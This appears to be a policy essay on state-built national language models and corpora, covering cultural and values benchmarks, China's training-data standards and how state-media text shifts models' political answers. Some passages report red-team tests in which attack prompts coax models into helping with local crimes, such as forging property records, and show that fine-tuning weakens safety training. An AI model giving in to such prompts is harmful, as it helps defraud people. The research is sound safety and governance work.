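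Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' answers to questions about local customs, without knowing which model had written them. On a five-point scale for cultural fit, GPT-4o scored 5.0 in Norwegian and the Nordic model scored 1.8. HyperClovaX scored higher than GPT-4o, 4.7 to 4.3, at continuing a passage from a Korean novel, but with so few raters, one person could have caused that difference.

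These models are old, and most of their makers don't disclose their training data, so the test can't isolate the effect of a documented corpus. It does show that a locally built model can still lack local knowledge. TNO's published scores for GPT-NL don't show whether it understands Dutch society better than a foreign model.

Some evidence favours home-built models. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares how well models answer questions about local culture in the local language and in English translation. For most languages, translating the question into English worked about as well or better. But models built in China, the United Arab Emirates and France gained more than other models from questions in their home language. Each gain is measured against the same model's results in English, so a model with poor English would also show a large gain, even if its answers were worse than a foreign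 model's.

A ministry should still test models in its own language before choosing one. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) finds that models rank in much the same order across languages, but the best model overall may not be the best for a particular language. Even a score for one language can be too coarse. Asking in Spanish instead of English helped more with questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia than it did on average for Spanish. A single Dutch score could hide similar differences between the Netherlands, Flanders and Suriname.

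### Whose values count as national?

Values are harder to test than knowledge of holidays. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models with scores for national values in six countries. Five of the models were closest to the United States. The models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the furthest from China's scores, and Mistral Large, from France, was not close to any of the six countries, including France. But two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were close to Iran, which raises doubts about what the method measures.

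Other researchers share that doubt. *GYROval* (2026) reports that scores for cultural values change a lot depending on how the question is worded. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises tests that rely on historical events, high culture or outsiders' stereotypes.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, sampling across age, gender, and region or ethnic group. When they used only some of these groups, their estimate of a country's values shifted. General questionnaires also poorly predicted what people would prioritize in a concrete situation, such as a family conflict. The shift between groups suggests that text by officials and newspaper editors of earlier generations probably can't represent a whole country's values in a corpus.

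### Local dangers and taboos

A home-built model might at least handle local risks better. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 leading models and 27 local ones in ten countries. Some prompts were meant to trick the model into helping with a local crime, such as forging property records to steal a Korean tenant's lump-sum deposit. Others were ordinary requests with a hidden local taboo, such as someone in Türkiye planning to throw away bread.

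Among the local models, those that gave in to the fewest attacks tended to give the most irrelevant or incoherent replies (correlation −0.81). Some looked safe because they couldn't process the question. The leading models also gave in often. GPT-5.4 gave in to 47% of attacks on average, from 34% in Türkiye to 64% in the Emirates, although the attacks differed by country and may not have been equally strong.

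Adapting a foreign model can also weaken its safety training. In Chae and colleagues' test, 15.6% of 750 attack prompts succeeded against Llama 3 8B, and two to three times as many succeeded against its Thai and Nordic versions. A country that trains a foreign model on its own text therefore has to repeat the safety tests, however carefully it chose the text.

### How official text changes a model's answers

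There is stronger evidence that text from a government can change what a model says about that government. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 more from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public web collection for training models, and found that 1.64% shared long passages with the articles. The share was 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions.

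Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were mostly copies on other sites, so a developer who recorded only web addresses would have missed the connection for about seven in eight.

To test the effect of such text, the team continued training Llama 2 13B, an open model. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects.

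Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, and chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their national language, models answering in that language gave answers more favourable to the government where the press was less free. That last result is only a correlation, and no one outside the companies knows exactly what their models were trained on.

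Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot of text with consistent phrasing, in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. A national corpus in a small language can easily meet all these conditions. Dutch court rulings, for example, reuse the same headings and stock phrases. But repetition alone doesn't make a text propaganda, and council papers can record objections as well as decisions. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as answers in English, or less so. The Dutch team could check its corpus by training one copy of a model further on council papers and another on news articles, then comparing their answers to questions about local government.

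The same mechanism can be useful. A smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, by Waight and colleagues, suggests that public health text also influences models. A national corpus could help a model give parents the right schedule for their country.

### When independent news opts out

Official text is hard to exclude from a web collection in some languages because there is so much of it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles from state media in two large web collections. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, more than half of them from outlets under government control. They supplied 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, all from editorially independent outlets. A source record is more useful if it notes who controls the editors as well as who owns the site.

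Opt-outs can tilt a corpus further toward government-controlled media. Among English state-media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump, from about 60%, to independent outlets that blocked crawlers. They applied 2025 labels to every year, which inflates these figures because the American agency behind Voice of America had just changed category. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

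State media make up only about 0.2% of English pages, so their effect on an English model is probably small, but it could be large in a language with few websites. The Swiss rule of honouring refusals is fair to owners, but it removes the outlets that object, and a government that wants its version of events read everywhere has little reason to object.

The documents a chatbot uses to answer questions matter too, especially for GPT-NL, which is meant mainly to answer from documents. Li and colleagues asked four models about 251 disputed territories. Access to state media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in 2.

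### The same records in a censor's hands

China requires provenance records that many campaigners would welcome. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard requires developers to keep collection records for text they gather, contracts for text they buy and authorisation for users' chats. They may not take pages whose owners forbid crawling, and they need consent from people whose personal information they use.

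The same standard requires developers to sample every source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use the source. The list of such content begins with violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. It also covers ethnic and gender discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy. A website could therefore be excluded because 6% of its content is political criticism, just as it could if 6% were racist abuse.

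Developers must then filter the data they do collect. Assessors check the records by drawing at least 1,000 self-collected items and looking for a timestamp and a source. They also read at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and 96% of these must pass. CSET doubts that the stricter rules are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

A companion standard specifically covers training data. CSET translated the 2024 draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* and notes in its introduction that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy when it published the translation.

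The Dutch procedure looks rather similar on paper. The GPT-NL team also samples each source, judges its risks, filters out harmful language and can reject a whole collection. The two differ in their aims and in what outsiders can check. Anyone can download the Dutch public corpus, read the risk levels and see whether the team has marked a critical source as harmful. The Chinese standard requires developers to tell users about a service's limits and the models behind it, but doesn't require them to publish training sources.

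| Record | Use for accountability | Use for censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each document | An author finds and removes her work | An official removes a whole newspaper |
| Risk level | A critic disputes the label | A developer learns which subjects to avoid |
| Link between speaker and recording | A speaker withdraws | Police identify the speaker |
| Language variety | A developer finds missing dialects | A ministry leaves out a minority language |

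Democracies also have political reasons for choosing languages. Kayser-Bril suggests that Spain's spending on Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan may partly be a way to outdo regional governments that want independence.

### Private selection is not neutral either

Supporters of national corpora can answer that companies also choose their models' training text, and do so in secret. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* argues that a model's region of origin affects its training text, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences. Noh (2026), in *The Data We Don't See*, adds that countries which don't govern their cultural data let others set the terms. Waight and colleagues' results support this argument, since OpenAI's models favoured Beijing in Chinese even though the company presumably never decided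 that they should.

This is a good argument against treating a commercial model as the neutral default, but it supports openness more than state selection. A company that publishes its training data, as the makers of OLMo do, gives critics as much to inspect as the Dutch state does, and a state that hid its exclusions would be no better than a secretive company.

A state also has more power than a company over the people who use its model. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can try another chatbot, but a resident with a question about a permit has only one municipality to ask. The question is also often about the state itself.

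### Who should be able to check

The simplest safeguard is a public list of sources, which the Dutch project already provides, but such a list doesn't show what the builders left out. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes content limits that a government imposes from bias that a model picks up from its training text. To tell the two apart in a corpus, an outsider needs a record of rejected sources and documents with the reason for each, like the ledger kept for the Polish corpus Wieszcz-XIX.

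A mixed governing board would include people other than officials. GPT-NL's Content Board partly does this because its members supply text, but they may have a financial interest in the model and don't necessarily represent the people it will serve. A broader board would include speakers of the missing varieties, such as Surinamese Dutch, and groups that have reason to fear surveillance. Members who lose a vote on whether to exclude a source should be able to publish their objections.

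Independent auditors could apply the Chinese standard's sampling method to rejected text. If 1% of the documents a project rejected were lawful criticism of the government, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. One such document might be a filter's mistake, but it would give the auditors a reason to look further.

Auditors should test the finished model too. They could ask it the same political questions in the national language and in English, and have people judge the answers without knowing which is which, as Waight and colleagues did. The judges should come from many parts of society, given what Yao and colleagues found about narrow groups.

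According to *GYROval*, state-funded model programmes increasingly require audits of how well a model fits local norms. Such an audit could be used to enforce conformity if a ministry decides what the norms are. To reduce that risk, parliament could appoint the auditors, who would publish their questions and results without needing the ministry's approval.
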